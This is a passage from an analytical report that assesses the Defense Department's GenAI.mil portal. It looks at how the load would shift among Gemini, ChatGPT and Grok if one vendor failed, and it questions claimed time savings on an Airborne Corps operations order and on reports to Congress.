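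How prompts are divided greatly affects how well the vendors can replace one another. If 90% of prompts still go to Gemini and it fails, ChatGPT and Grok together would have to handle ten times their usual load. If the three products have equal shares and one fails, the other two would each have to handle only 50% more than usual. Computing capacity is already scarce, so the department might not have enough for a tenfold increase.

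It would also help to know how many people regularly use more than one product. These users could probably switch most easily, because they already know how a second model behaves.

### An operations order in six weeks

The most detailed claim of time saved concerns the XVIII Airborne Corps' exercise order. Nine people wrote it in six weeks, which is 15% to 23% of the six to nine months that the department says is normal. Michael (2026), in written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, called the order an important example of the portal's effect.

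The department compared the corps's time with how long such orders took in the past, not with how long another team needed for the same exercise without AI. The corps might have beaten the usual time even without AI, because the exercise may have been simpler than most or the staff may have reused large parts of an old order. Those factors probably don't explain the whole difference.

It is less clear how much labour the corps saved. Nine people worked for six weeks, a total of 54 person-weeks. Michael described the traditional method as a team of technical writers reproducing the expertise of hundreds of senior officers, while Military Times wrote of "a much larger staff". Neither description gives the size of the usual team, so there is no total to compare with the 54 person-weeks.

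The corps may also have had expert help. CDAO's GenAI.mil Task Force places technical specialists in military units and has worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). If those specialists worked on this order, a unit with only the software should expect a smaller saving.

Nobody appears to have published a check of the order's quality. Michael said such orders usually run to more than 2,000 pages, and one of the main dangers at that length is that the parts contradict each other. For example, the supply section might route fuel trucks over a bridge listed for closure in the engineering section. An independent team could count such contradictions in this order and in an older one.

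The writers did have time to look for mistakes. If the new order was as long as a typical one, each of the nine had about seven pages to check per working day.

### A report to Congress in five hours

Michael's claim about reports to Congress is much weaker evidence. In his June speech, he imagined an employee discovering that AI could draft an annual report in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. He did not name the report or the office, or say that anyone had timed the work. He may have had a real case in mind, but the numbers are best read as an illustration.

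The report to Congress that Glassman described in April was real, though he did not name it either. After about a week, the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. They were judging their own work and reporting to a boss who had told them to use the portal. Glassman did not say how many hours the report took, and a week of a team's time could be far more than five hours.

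It also isn't clear whether Michael's five hours include checking. If a report contains 120 facts and each takes two minutes to verify, checking takes four of the five hours and leaves one for everything else. But even if staff spent 20 more hours on checking, the total would be 25 hours instead of 200.

Savings on that scale would make an office more dependent on AI, though not necessarily on one vendor. If an office used to finishing reports in five hours lost AI altogether, each report would take 195 hours longer. If it lost only Gemini, and ChatGPT could do the job nearly as well, it might lose a few days while people adjusted.

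CDAO has made a broader claim, that users are "cutting many tasks from months to days", without naming the tasks. Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with PCs. He has a point about the department as a whole, because people fill the hours they save with other work. Single tasks are easier to measure, since an office that writes the same report every year could record how long drafting and checking take and how many errors reviewers find. Michael said in June that the department does case studies of how people use the portal, but it doesn't seem to have published them.
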